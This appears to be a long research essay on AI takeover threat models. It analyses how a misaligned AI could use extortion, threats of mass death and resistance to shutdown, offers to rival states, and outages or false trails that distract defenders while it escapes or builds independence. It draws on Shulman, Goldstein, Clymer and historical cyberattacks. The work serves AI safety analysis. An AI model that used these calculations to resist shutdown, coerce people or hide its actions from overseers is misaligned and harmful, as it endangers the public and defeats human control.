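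An article on cyber threats in War on the Rocks points out that coercion often fails with other weapons too. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly puts the success rate of coercion by strong states at only about a third. His figure and the 4 percent figure measure different things, so they don't show how much worse cyber threats work than military ones. But they suggest that an AI would be attempting something powerful governments often fail at.

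Rivalry between states may be a poor guide to how an AI would behave for other reasons. States generally held back in this period. Valeriano and Jensen found that only 89 of the 272 operations drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were low-level, such as defacing websites. Rival governments expect to go on living with each other, so they have reason to keep disputes from escalating. An AI that expects to be gone by next month might threaten much worse.

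The comparison can also overstate the AI's leverage. A developer may be able to switch off an AI that threatens it, an option China does not have against the United States. Rival states also have embassies and decades of experience in judging each other's threats, while a government dealing with a hostile AI for the first time would have neither. Extortion can sometimes work without them, though, as when ransomware victims pay criminals whom they cannot identify and have little reason to trust.

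### Why the promise to stop is hard to believe

An extortionist has to persuade the victim that it is ready to do harm, but will not if it gets its way. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) argues that severe and highly credible threats can fail because the target does not believe that complying will spare it. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more credible also tend to make the assurance less credible.

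In the payment example, the AI might cause a second outage to show that it is serious. Officials then raise their estimate of the probability of another outage from 0.5 to 0.8 if they refuse. But because they have now seen the AI attack twice, they also raise it from 0.3 to 0.7 if they comply. Complying now lowers the probability by only 0.1 instead of 0.2, so the most they should concede falls from $2 billion to $1 billion.

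A government might still comply if it could hold the AI to its promise. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) explains why that could be difficult, using a model of war from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

In the model, two sides bargain over a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, side A wins the pot with probability p and side B wins it otherwise, but the war destroys a share d of it. A expects p(1 − d) from fighting, and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Together they expect only 1 − d, so some peaceful division is always better for both. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from war, and both do better with any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

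Goldstein discusses two main reasons wars happen anyway. The sides may disagree about who would win, or they may not trust each other to keep a deal that both would like.

Humans and an AI are likely to disagree about who would win a conflict. Test scores can't be converted into odds of winning, there has been no earlier conflict to learn from, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar settings. This uncertainty makes bluffing more tempting and genuine threats harder to tell from bluffs. Goldstein also expects many people to keep thinking of AIs as docile tools. Officials who are certain they would win have no reason to bargain.

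Lack of trust, which Goldstein calls a commitment problem, can prevent a deal even when both sides agree on their chances of winning a war. The problem arises when one side expects to become stronger. Suppose humans and an AI divide a pot worth 1 in each of two rounds, and whoever wins a war in the first round gets what is left of both pots. Humans would win a war now with probability 0.9, and war destroys a fifth of each pot. If they fight now, they can therefore expect 0.72 from each pot, or 1.44 in total.

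If both sides keep the peace, the AI grows stronger, and by the second round it would win a war with probability 0.8. It can then insist on at least 0.64 of the second pot, leaving humans with at most 0.36. Even if the AI gives humans the whole first pot, they get no more than 1.36 from peace, so they do better by fighting immediately.

Both sides would do better if the AI gave up the first pot and promised to take only half of the second. Humans would get 1.5, and the AI would get 0.5 instead of the 0.16 it expects from war. But by the second round the AI would be strong enough to demand more, and humans know this in advance. A government facing extortion has a similar choice between conceding now and trying to shut the AI down while it still can.

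Goldstein thinks AI is especially likely to create such shifts in power, because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve their successors. A concession can also shift power. He compares this to a dispute over strategic high ground, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever gets the territory gains an advantage in the next fight. The same is true of disputes over whether humans keep an off-switch and whether an AI may improve itself. Even a compromise that allows only a little self-improvement makes the AI somewhat stronger.

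Goldstein's argument only partly applies to extortion. He is writing about war, and about AIs that together have roughly human-level power, so a single AI with one working attack would have less bargaining power. He also notes Fearon's later finding that rational opponents may still be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually. And a government might be able to make an AI's promises more believable. Goldstein suggests limiting the growth of AI capabilities, or giving AIs property and contract rights so that they benefit from continued trade and have something to lose. Such arrangements would have to exist before the AI made its threat, because a government is unlikely to set them up with an AI that has just stopped the country's payments.

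### What the AI asks for

An AI has a better chance of getting a small concession from a company or a single person. Suppose an AI threatens a disruption that would cost a company $50 million, and the directors think it has a 60% chance of happening if they refuse to pay and a 20% chance if they pay. They should be willing to pay up to $20 million. They can pay within a day without a parliament's approval, and they may prefer to keep the payment secret. The AI can pretend to be a criminal gang, since a gang would also demand money. In tests, some AI models have made small demands of this kind by threatening to reveal an employee's secrets.

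The AI would gain money, information or somebody's silence. These could help with a takeover if it used them to rent computers or hire people, but they wouldn't give it control by themselves. To collect a large sum, it would also have to extort many victims, any of whom might call the police. The company can more easily risk the AI breaking its promise because paying probably won't make the AI strong enough to dominate it.

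A government would have more reason to worry about a demand for computing power. It could order a company to lend the AI some existing machines within days, but it could also cut off the AI's access once the banks had repaired their systems. New data centres would give the AI more computing power, but they would take years to build. Either way, the AI would become stronger and could make a more serious threat next time.

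Legal standing would be even harder to extort. An AI might demand the right to own property, or a law against deleting it. Legislators would have to pass either measure in public, courts and officials would have to apply it, and a later government could repeal it. The AI would depend on the institutions it had just threatened. To keep its rights, it would have to maintain the threat for years or become so powerful that it no longer needed the law.

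A demand not to shut the AI down is simpler to meet, but meeting it could be extremely expensive. Suppose officials believe that leaving the AI on indefinitely adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, and they value the loss from that catastrophe at $100 trillion. The concession then has an expected cost of $100 billion, fifty times the $2 billion that avoiding the outage was worth. A threat of mass death would make H far larger, but the problem of trust would remain.

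The AI has to trust the government as well. Gartzke expects victims to go back on their concessions once they have found and fixed the weakness. Officials could promise to leave the AI running, spend a month moving the banks to other systems, and then switch it off. If the AI foresaw this, it might demand that they remove the off-switch, but they would have more reason to refuse that than any other concession.

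A short delay is more plausible. If leaving the AI on for one week carries a hundredth of the risk of leaving it on indefinitely, the delay costs $1 billion. That is less than the $2 billion it is worth to the government, so officials might reasonably agree to it while the banks look for the weakness. If the banks succeed and the probabilities fall to 0.2 and 0.15, a second week is worth only $0.5 billion but still costs $1 billion, so officials should refuse. The AI would have gained one week, which would be useful only if it could do something in that time the government could not reverse.

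## Could a threat of mass death stop humans from shutting an AI down?

An AI that threatened to kill most of a country's people might delay a shutdown for much longer than one that threatened the country's payment system. Carl Shulman described such a threat in his 2023 interview with Patel and explained what the AI would do with the time it gained. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also mentions AIs using new weapons to extort humans, but only in passing.

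### Shulman's hostage scenario

The scenario begins after misaligned AIs have taken over the software meant to control them, but before humans have built an economy of robots for them to seize. The AIs are far better at science than people, but they still run in server farms that people could destroy. They therefore need a weapon that depends more on knowledge than on large amounts of equipment. Shulman thinks a biological weapon fits best.

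Humans then discover that the AIs are hostile and consider destroying the servers. The AIs demonstrate that they could kill most people in every country, and demand that nobody interfere with them. While governments hesitate, the AIs build robots and factories that can keep running without humans. The AIs also promise to treat humanity well and offer technology and protection to countries, factions and leaders that help them.

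Shulman compares this with mutually assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither wants to attack first. A government deals very differently with such a power than with a criminal or a disobedient employee. He thinks the threat would give the AIs considerable influence and deter many of the countermeasures humans might otherwise take, but wouldn't be enough for a takeover.

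### Why stopping a shutdown asks less than forcing a surrender

A government can obey a demand to leave the AI's servers alone by doing nothing. It doesn't have to hand anything over or publicly admit that it has given in, and if its ministers can't agree, the AI still gets its way. Surrender would require officials to give up control of the army and the police and then keep following orders, any of which people might refuse.

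A threat to retaliate against a shutdown is also easier to believe than a threat made to gain another data centre, because an AI facing shutdown has little left to lose. An AI that made the threat to gain a data centre would be risking its existence for something it could do without.

An AI may stop running even if humans leave its servers alone, because the servers need electricity, spare parts and people to repair them. For example, they will lose power if the workers at a power station stay at home. To prevent that, the AI has to make them go to work every day, which is compellence.

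The AI is also asking humans to stand by while it becomes independent of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a possible security dilemma, in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Factories the AI builds to protect itself would give humans more reason to attack.

### Would governments accept the deaths?

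Patel objected that governments would rather lose most of their people than lose all power to an AI, because an AI that makes such a threat is obviously planning to take over. Shulman replied that governments would not be certain of this. They would expect to die if they attacked, but if they waited, they might catch up with the AI, or its promises might turn out to be true.

Suppose, for illustration, that permanently losing control to the AI counts as a loss of 100 and the threatened mass death as a loss of 50. Officials think there is a 60 percent chance that the AI would carry out its threat if they shut it down, so shutting it down has an expected loss of 30. If a takeover is otherwise certain, as Patel assumes, leaving the AI on has an expected loss of 100, and they should shut it down. If they think the chance of a takeover is only 25 percent, leaving it on has an expected loss of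 25, and they should not shut it down.

They could also wait a month and then shut it down. Suppose the delay gives the AI a 2 percent chance of permanently escaping human control, but defenders use the time to look for the weapon and prepare medical care. If they reduce the chance of mass death from 60 to 50 percent, the expected loss is 2 + 0.98 × 0.5 × 50, or 26.5, so the delay is worthwhile. If they don't reduce it at all, the expected loss is 31.4, and it would have been better to act at once. So even a government that agreed with Patel might wait, as long as it expected to use the time better than the AI would.

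The AI would have to deter every government that could reach its servers, and if even one thought the threat was a bluff, it might shut the AI down. Shulman suggests the AI could also threaten individual leaders with assassination. That might work on a leader who would otherwise accept enormous losses to keep the country free, although deputies or military commanders might carry on without them.

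### What nuclear threats have achieved

The closest precedent is nuclear blackmail, and political scientists disagree about how well it works. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue that nuclear weapons may help states deter but do not help them compel. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, they examine 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened force. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

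Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those without. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the figure was 16 percent. After allowing for the stakes, conventional strength and other factors, the success rates of nuclear and non-nuclear challengers did not differ detectably. In 1982, for example, Argentina refused to leave the Falkland Islands even though Britain had nuclear weapons.

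Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 52 pairs of opposing nuclear-armed states in crises and found instead that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that this state expects to lose less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, which also uses 52 pairs, finds that the state with nuclear superiority was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

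Each side has criticised the other's data. Kroenig points out that some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's results imply that weak states coerce better than strong ones, which he considers a sign of faulty coding. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply in *Standoffs* that about 85 percent of the crises in the database Kroenig drew on contain no coercive threat. Many studies using such data also count the 1991 Gulf War as an American crisis victory, although Iraq rejected the ultimatum and the United States had to fight. Higgins et al. found in *Survivability Not Superiority* that Kroenig's result disappears under other reasonable ways of coding and modelling the crises.

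Most of these cases are little help in judging threats of mass death, because having nuclear weapons is not the same as threatening to use them. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten cases since 1945 in which a country demanded change and openly or implicitly threatened a nuclear attack. Three of these threats had some success: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and to the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

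Ten cases are far too few to establish a reliable success rate, but Downes and Glaser's explanation is useful here. States that expect a nuclear threat can back down before anyone makes it, so those that remain in a crisis tend to be determined. A surprise threat can also catch a less determined opponent. Japan, for example, did not know about the atomic bomb until the United States used it on Hiroshima. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026), the published version, keeps this distinction between expected and surprise threats.

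An AI that suddenly revealed a biological weapon would have a similar advantage of surprise. But Japan was already losing the war and faced invasion if it fought on. A government that still controlled the AI's electricity supply would be in a much stronger position than Japan was.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons for doubting nuclear blackmail also apply only partly to an AI. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing things, and a biological weapon wouldn't help an AI run a power station either. But states also hesitate to use nuclear weapons because they fear an international backlash and because their survival is rarely at stake when they make compellent threats. An AI facing shutdown would have little reason to worry about a backlash, and its survival would be at stake. The nuclear evidence therefore better supports the idea that an AI could delay a shutdown than the idea that it could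 force a surrender.

### Does the AI need the people it threatens?

If the AI carried out its threat, it would kill people who produce its electricity, repair its servers and make its chips. Officials who know this have reason to doubt that it would act on the threat over a minor demand. They have less reason to doubt it when they are about to shut the AI down, because it would then lose those workers anyway.

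The AI might also need fewer people than it seems to. It could do without a chip factory until its existing chips wore out. If most other users of electricity were gone, a smaller supply might be enough for its servers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) notes that an AI depends on some humans more than on others, so it might threaten those whose work it needs least.

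Shulman mentions a version of the threat in which the AI has countermeasures and spares those who surrender. This could preserve part of its workforce, but the AI would have to protect the right people and get them to keep working for it after it had killed most of the population. These workers would include the people best placed to switch it off.

The AI also has to be able to retaliate after it has lost its servers. Nuclear powers solve this by protecting enough weapons to strike back after a first attack. If the AI's weapon depends on its servers, humans can remove the threat by destroying them quickly. If the weapon works without them, the threat remains after a shutdown, and governments have a much stronger reason to wait.

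### Proving the threat and promising restraint

An AI that announced its threat before it had a working weapon would invite an immediate attack. States can sometimes make such threats without being attacked. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) revisits his argument that a country may gain some of the benefits of nuclear deterrence without building the weapons. But an early attack on an AI's servers could also destroy its ability to finish the weapon.

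The AI would need to prove that it had the weapon. Patel suggested a harmless demonstration, such as a biological agent that turned everybody blue. Like a short test outage, this would give investigators something to study, so the AI might prefer to keep its claims vague. Perkovich (2026) argues in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* that imprecise discussion of nuclear weapons lets leaders who make nuclear threats create more fear. Governments could resist an AI's vague claims better if they had experts who could judge its abilities, but a mistaken judgement could lead to millions of deaths.

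Even an AI with a proven weapon would gain nothing by using it after its own destruction, so officials might doubt its threat. The AI could try to remove their doubts by making retaliation automatic. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that better ways for AIs to commit themselves could make coercion with AI-controlled weapons more common, and that taking humans out of such decisions could be disastrous if a warning system gave a false alarm. Automatic retaliation would also endanger an AI that still needed people, since an ordinary power failure might look like a shutdown and trigger it.

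The AI would have more trouble making its promise of restraint believable. Shulman accepts that humans would struggle to tell whether its promises of good treatment were true. The AI has a selfish reason to keep some humans alive while it needs them as workers, but that reason disappears as it builds their replacements. A binding agreement might help, but the AI may later be clever enough to get around it. The *Human-AI Mutualism* paper concludes that such agreements are most likely to work if humans make them while they still have leverage. Humans have lost much of that leverage by the time an AI can credibly threaten mass death.

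Humans and AIs would also find it difficult to agree on limits to a war. Two states can each promise to spare the other's cities, but an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory to spare. Goldstein argues that this asymmetry could prevent an agreement even if both sides wanted to avoid total war.

### Is such a threat cheap?

A biological weapon could require very few resources relative to the deaths it caused, so it would fit the definition of cheap disruption, but it might still require more than an AI would have early on. Shulman says the Soviet biological weapons programme employed something like 50,000 people and did not achieve much with the technology of its day. He expects much more from AIs, but he is describing AIs after a huge increase in their abilities, not the systems of 2023.

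After designing a weapon, the AI would also have to make and deliver it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* includes gaining access to manufacturing facilities as a separate step. An AI without robots would probably need human help, so more people could report it. It also could not rehearse the full attack with the weapon, whereas it could test an outage on a small scale.

### Offers to countries, factions and leaders

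The threat gives the AI time, but it still needs people to build the factories. Shulman expects the AI to look for partners among countries that have fallen behind in AI or are at odds with the rest of the world. If the United States were ahead, the AI might approach North Korea, China or Russia. The partner would provide workers and server farms under the AI's control in return for advanced technology. Some of the benefits could be immediate and easy to check, and each government would worry that a rival might accept the offer if it refused.

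Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army, though he could imagine the AI pretending to be a criminal group that needed servers. Shulman answered that the AI could be an extremely good negotiator. It could argue that it had never chosen the officials who governed it and meant humanity no harm, and back these arguments with threats.

Shulman pointed to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. Most of the soldiers who overthrew the empire were local people who resented its rule, and the Spanish gradually subjugated these allies too. He thinks this makes it more plausible that human factions would do much of the AI's work. But the Spanish could fight alongside their allies from the start, while an AI without robots would first need its partner to trust it, and today's governments know what happened to the allies of the Spanish.

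The offers could be more useful to the AI than the threat. A nuclear-armed country's arsenal would protect servers located there, so the AI might not need a biological weapon. Shulman also expects AI to improve a partner's weapons quickly, which could soon make the partner too dangerous to attack. Threatening mass death could deter potential partners, because a government has little reason to shelter an AI that might kill its people next. Even if the AI made its offers quietly, a government that refused could expose it by warning the others.

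### When the AI no longer needs people

An AI with its own power stations, repair robots and chip factories could carry out its threat and survive. Shulman imagines a "seed", a small, isolated facility with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial civilisation. Once the AI had a seed, it could use its weapons freely, because it would not care much about losing its other copies. Shulman calls the seed an extreme technological demand. With today's technology it would have to be very large, so the AI would probably have to invent more compact ways of manufacturing first.

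If an AI could survive without human workers, its threat of mass death would be much more believable, but so would the fear that it would kill people even if they complied. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that catastrophe is not guaranteed even when an AI is misaligned and far stronger than humans. Its bleakest case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI that could replace every human worker would come close to this case, and it would have little reason to bargain with people over a shutdown.

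Governments that foresaw this would have a reason to attack before the AI was ready. In the earlier example, waiting a month gave the AI a 2 percent chance of escaping human control. If its factories were almost finished and that chance was 20 percent, waiting would have an expected loss of 40, even if defenders again reduced the chance of mass death to 50 percent, while the expected loss from shutting the AI down immediately would still be 30. The threat could stop working shortly before the AI became independent, unless the AI had hidden its progress or found a partner strong enough to protect it.

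## Can a disruptive attack hide another move?

A diversion works if the people who could stop the AI's other action stay busy until it has finished.

### Attention and alarm

Few people in any organisation can trace a strange payment or work out what a server has been doing, and during an outage most of them work on the outage. Automated checks keep running, but somebody has to read the warnings and decide what to do. A warning that would normally get an answer in minutes may wait for hours, which gives the attacker more time.

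The same outage also puts people on alert. Outside investigators arrive, managers bring in emergency rules, and engineers inspect systems that nobody had looked at for months. These measures usually last longer than the outage.

Which effect matters more depends mainly on how long the hidden action takes. Suppose defenders normally have a 10 percent chance each day of noticing it. A two-day outage cuts this to 2 percent while it lasts, and then the investigation raises it to 30 percent. The chance that the action finishes unnoticed is:

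| Length of hidden action | No outage | Two-day outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90% | 98% |
| 2 days | 81% | 96% |
| 3 days | 73% | 67% |
| 5 days | 59% | 33% |
| 10 days | 35% | 6% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever defenders stay alert for longer than they are distracted. The outage helps with an action that can be finished before it ends, but soon hinders one that takes longer.

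The traces an action leaves also matter if defenders can still undo it after finding them. Suppose the action takes one day, and investigators later find and reverse it 60 percent of the time after an outage but only 20 percent of the time otherwise. The attacker's overall chance of success is then 39 percent with the outage and 72 percent without it. An AI that copies itself to outside computers faces this risk because the copying might take a day, but the copies would have to run undiscovered for months.

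### The Banco de Chile theft

On 24 May 2018, thieves used a virus as a diversion while they stole about $10 million from Banco de Chile, one of Chile's largest banks. Iturrieta and Sherwood (2018) reported that the virus prompted the bank to disconnect 9,000 branch computers to protect customers' accounts. Meanwhile, the thieves sent fraudulent payments through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. Most of the money went to Hong Kong.

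The virus damaged some servers and staff terminals, but much of the disruption came from the bank disconnecting its computers in response. This affected branches, telephone banking and large payments between institutions, and the bank needed help with those payments from Chile's central bank.

According to BNamericas' *Cybercrime Watch*, the bank's chief executive, Eduardo Ebensperger, told the newspaper La Tercera that the bank had concentrated on protecting customers' accounts, which gave the thieves time to steal the bank's own money. His account fits the attention effect well. Staff then found strange SWIFT transactions and realised that the virus might not be the real problem. Tripwire's *Banco de Chile says virus infiltrated its computer systems, stole $10M* reports four fraudulent transactions.

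The diversion seems to have gained the thieves only hours. The bank cancelled some transfers and said it recovered a significant part of the money within hours by contacting the receiving banks. It eventually wrote off about $9.9 million. If the write-off covered only the money it could not recover, the thieves had first moved considerably more than $10 million.

The public learned of the theft later. In June, Farren, the head of Chile's banking regulator, told senators that the bank was still working out whether the attack had affected its own accounts (*Presentación Situación Incidente Operacional*, 2018). Ebensperger confirmed the theft on 9 June, 16 days after the attack. The bank's financial statements for May already included a provision of 8,672 million pesos, of which about 6,800 million ($10.8 million) was for the incident itself.

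Nobody can say whether the bank would have caught the transfers sooner without the virus, and the main source is an executive explaining his own bank's loss. But his account is plausible, and it shows that a diversion can be fairly small, because the virus had to occupy the bank's staff and could do so without stopping a country's payments. Farren's later briefing, *Presentación Situación Incidente Operacional Banco de Chile* (2018), mentions only 48 customer complaints that the bank had linked to the incident by mid-June.

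Officials and banks kept responding long after the distraction ended. Farren's agency warned other banks, inspected Banco de Chile and summoned the 11 institutions that handled the most transactions. The bank set up a new cybersecurity division in June. *Chile to seek cybersecurity advice after hackers rob bank* (The Star, 2018) reported that the government and the banks also turned to an international organisation for advice. A timeline from Chile's financial regulator, the CMF, runs from an industry-wide review of SWIFT security that June to a new department for cyber risk in April 2019. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since the regulator had issued cybersecurity rules in January 2018 and Congress was already debating a new banking law.

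None of this did much harm to the thieves. Microsoft's forensic analysis attributed the theft to a sophisticated international group, probably from eastern Europe or Asia. Once the group had the money, it no longer needed the bank's trust or its computers. A misaligned AI running on its developer's servers would still be there when investigators arrived. It would also need far more than the thieves took, since they got less than 0.02 percent of the bank's assets.

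### Flooded websites and fraud

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, had warned banks about such diversions more than five years earlier, on 21 December 2012. It said criminals were using denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until customers can't use it, to distract bank staff while stealing from customers' accounts.

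Three days later, thieves began moving more than $900,000 out of a California construction company's accounts. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the company's bank, Bank of the West, came under a denial-of-service attack soon afterwards. The attack started too late to hide the first transfers as they happened, but it could have delayed staff in noticing them and recalling the money.

The timing doesn't prove that the thieves were responsible for both. Another group was flooding the websites of large American banks that winter, apparently without stealing anything. But those floods would also have made the attack better cover for a theft, because a bank used to flooded websites has less reason to check what else is going on. An AI might likewise prefer a common kind of disruption to a spectacular one, since it would cause less alarm.

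### Blaming somebody else

An attacker can also try to make investigators blame somebody else. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware later named Olympic Destroyer took down the Games' website and the stadium's wireless network. Some visitors couldn't print their tickets. The organisers restored most services within about 12 hours.

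Parts of the program looked like the work of hackers linked to North Korea, and other parts resembled code from Chinese groups. In March, the security company Kaspersky showed that the strongest clue was forged. A hidden technical fingerprint exactly matched one from a North Korean program, but it did not fit the code it was attached to. By then, American officials had told *The Washington Post* that Russian military intelligence was responsible. In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged six Russian officers over this and other attacks.

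The false trail held up in public for only a few weeks, which would be long enough to cover a two-day action but not to protect an AI that needed a year to build factories. Formal charges took more than two and a half years, however, and a government that wants that much certainty before it acts gives the attacker more time. Participants in a RAND crisis exercise had to decide how to respond while still unsure who was attacking.

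An AI might be harder to identify than the Russian officers were, because investigators often compare an attack with the past habits of known groups, and a new attacker has no earlier attacks to compare. But unlike most state hackers, an AI usually works on computers whose owner could give evidence about it. If its developer keeps reliable records of its activity, investigators can check them.

### Wars that an AI might provoke

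A war between great powers would occupy governments for much longer than an outage would. In Clymer's story from early 2025, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a misaligned AI called U3 provokes such a war. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls the story his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction.

U3 uses false intelligence to convince the CIA that China will invade Taiwan, and to convince China's leaders that the United States will attack their AI supply chains. It then sends a fake order that causes an American ship to fire first. Within two weeks, the two countries have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles.

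U3 starts this war mainly to make the two militaries use up their missiles on each other, not to distract them. It already has a biological weapon, but it worries that the surviving armed forces could destroy the industrial bases it has hidden around the world. U3 expects to win even without the war and starts it to improve its odds, so the plot doesn't depend on it. The war helps U3 later, when the two militaries attack its bases with the few missiles they have left.

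The war also gives U3 some cover. When people start falling ill, television viewers wonder whether China is involved. But officials are already suspicious about how the war began, which makes the nuclear exchange U3 had hoped for less likely. Once the disease spreads, the two countries quickly make a treaty against whoever is behind it. They act too late to save most people, because U3 has already released the weapon.

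Clymer assumes that, before any of this happens, U3 already secretly controls its developer's data centres, monitors American and Chinese intelligence, and can break into military communications. An AI with that much access could probably find out about an investigation early and obstruct it quietly. The war also destroys data centres in China, where copies of U3 are running, a loss that Clymer doesn't discuss.

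In the main example in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an AI sets up a smaller AI in a remote data centre, outside its company's supervision. The smaller AI starts a pandemic disguised as a natural outbreak or a terrorist attack. As the pandemic disrupts infrastructure, the government becomes less able to detect the AI or respond to it. The paper mentions a war between great powers only as an alternative. The pandemic is much closer to a diversion than Clymer's war is, and its disguise also directs suspicion away from the AI.

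It is less clear whether this AI needs a diversion. In the scenario, it attempts a takeover only after gathering enough resources and influence to "confidently overpower humanity". An AI in that position could presumably survive being noticed. The pandemic would be more useful to a weaker AI whose remote copy was still easy to switch off. A pandemic would last for months, so it could hide a longer project than an outage could. But governments would investigate its origin, and sick workers could not maintain the AI's electricity supply. Wasil and his co-authors call this particular scenario "quite unlikely" on its own, and expect such an AI could devise far more sophisticated plans.

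Both stories illustrate a danger, so they are more useful for working out what a diversion would require than for judging whether it would work. They also leave out much of the alarm that a war would cause. Governments at war guard power stations, watch networks for sabotage and take closer control of important companies, which could include the AI's developer.

A trusted AI might gain more from the work a war creates. Wasil and colleagues also imagine a scenario in which an AI designs weapons that people do not understand, the US government feels it must deploy them to keep up with its adversaries, and the weapons later act on their own to overpower humanity. The weapons enter service because officials want the AI's help, and rivalry between countries may be enough to create that pressure without a war.

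### Who would benefit from a diversion?

An AI that people already trust has little need for a diversion. In the paper on emergency preparedness, the AI produces research breakthroughs, and company executives respond by deploying it more widely and giving it more computing power. U3 goes further and controls the results of its developer's safety experiments, so it chooses what the researchers see. Both AIs gain most of their power quietly, which fits the general argument for waiting.

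Suppose the AI in the earlier example is trusted, so defenders have only a 1 percent chance each day of noticing its hidden action, and an outage cuts this to 0.2 percent. The outage then raises the AI's chance of finishing a two-day action unnoticed from 98 percent to 99.6 percent, a gain that hardly justifies attacking a bank. If the AI has misjudged and the action takes ten days, the investigation that follows the outage cuts its chance of finishing unnoticed from 90 percent to 6 percent.

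A trusted AI might still use a diversion to hide a brief, irreversible action that people would easily notice on a normal day. Publishing its own weights might be one such action. Wasil and his co-authors point out that once other people have a model's weights, no government can "unrelease" them. But publishing the weights might not give the AI much power, because someone with enough chips would still have to run the model, and might retrain it for purposes the AI did not share.

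An AI already under suspicion has a much better reason to try a diversion. Suppose engineers are reading its records and have a 40 percent chance each day of finding what it is hiding. If an outage cuts that chance to 8 percent for two days, the AI's chance of finishing a two-day action undetected rises from 36 percent to 85 percent. The alarm caused by the outage matters less, because the engineers were already searching as hard as they could.

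An AI that has been exposed has no secrecy left to protect. The clearest diversion in Clymer's scenario comes after U3 has revealed itself and is fighting the remaining armies. U3 sets up fake bases with a handful of soldiers and some empty boxes, and its enemies waste missiles on them.

If a suspected AI is still under its developer's control, the developer may switch it off instead of investigating it, because that takes fewer people and less time. An outage at the developer would distract its engineers but also make the AI an obvious suspect, while an outage at a distant bank might not distract them at all. In the example, the AI does better to act quietly if there is more than about a 57 percent chance that the developer responds by switching it off immediately.

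## Can disruption weaken defenders for long enough to matter?

An attack that weakens defenders helps an AI only if they stay weak until the AI has finished whatever they would have stopped. Unlike a diversion, which keeps defenders busy, the attacks in this section would leave them without the electricity, communications or staff they need to act, even if they knew what was happening.

### Three days against two hours, two weeks and a year

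Suppose an AI cuts off a country's electricity for three days, and the defenders can do nothing until the power returns. If the AI needs two hours to lock its developers out of their own computers, it finishes almost three days before the defenders can respond. If it needs two weeks to move equipment to a site it controls, it is about a fifth of the way through when they can respond. If it needs a year to build factories, it has done less than 1 percent of the work by then.

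The AI could try to keep the country dark by causing one outage after another. The last column below shows its chance of success if each attack has a 90 percent chance of working.

| Length of the AI's step | Share finished in three days | Outages needed in a row | Chance that all of them work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | All of it | 1 | 90% |
| 2 weeks | 21% | 5 | 59% |
| 1 year | 0.8% | 122 | About 1 in 380,000 |

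These figures assume that every attack is equally likely to succeed. Defenders would probably make later attacks harder by repairing weaknesses and guarding what remained, so the true chance of a long run of successful attacks should be lower.

The defenders may also recover well before the public does. In March 2022, a cyberattack on Ukrtelecom, Ukraine's largest landline operator, cut the company's connectivity by 85 percent. Part of that drop was deliberate. Ukrtelecom restricted service to most private and business customers to keep the army and critical infrastructure online. It had largely restored service by the next day, and the government said military operations were unaffected. An AI that judged the attack by the number of homes disconnected would have badly overestimated its effect on the army.

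On the other hand, a long project may need protection only briefly. Building a factory takes a year, but an armed group could seize an existing one in hours. They would then have to hold it when the defenders recovered. A short outage is therefore most useful for a quick step that the defenders can't later reverse.

### Viasat and the invasion of Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, one hour before Russian troops crossed the border, Russian military intelligence cut off several thousand satellite internet customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Those customers used a satellite owned by the American company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's army and police. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, Bateman (2022) has no doubt that the main aim was to disrupt Ukrainian communications as the invasion began.

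Viasat says it largely stabilised the network within hours and fully stabilised it within several days. Customers whose modems had stopped working waited much longer. Some modems stayed offline for more than two weeks, and the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, according to Via Satellite (2022). The disruption was long enough to help with a surprise attack and the first days of an advance, but Russia's attempt to capture Kyiv lasted about five weeks and failed.

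It is unclear how much the outage weakened the Ukrainian army even in those first days. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, initially described a huge loss of communications. He later said the army had used Viasat only as a backup and that its main landlines had kept working. Commanders near Kyiv reported losing contact with front-line soldiers, but they blamed radio jamming. Bateman finds it plausible that losing Viasat made this worse. Terminals for Starlink, another satellite network, began arriving four days after the attack, so Ukraine soon had a partial substitute.

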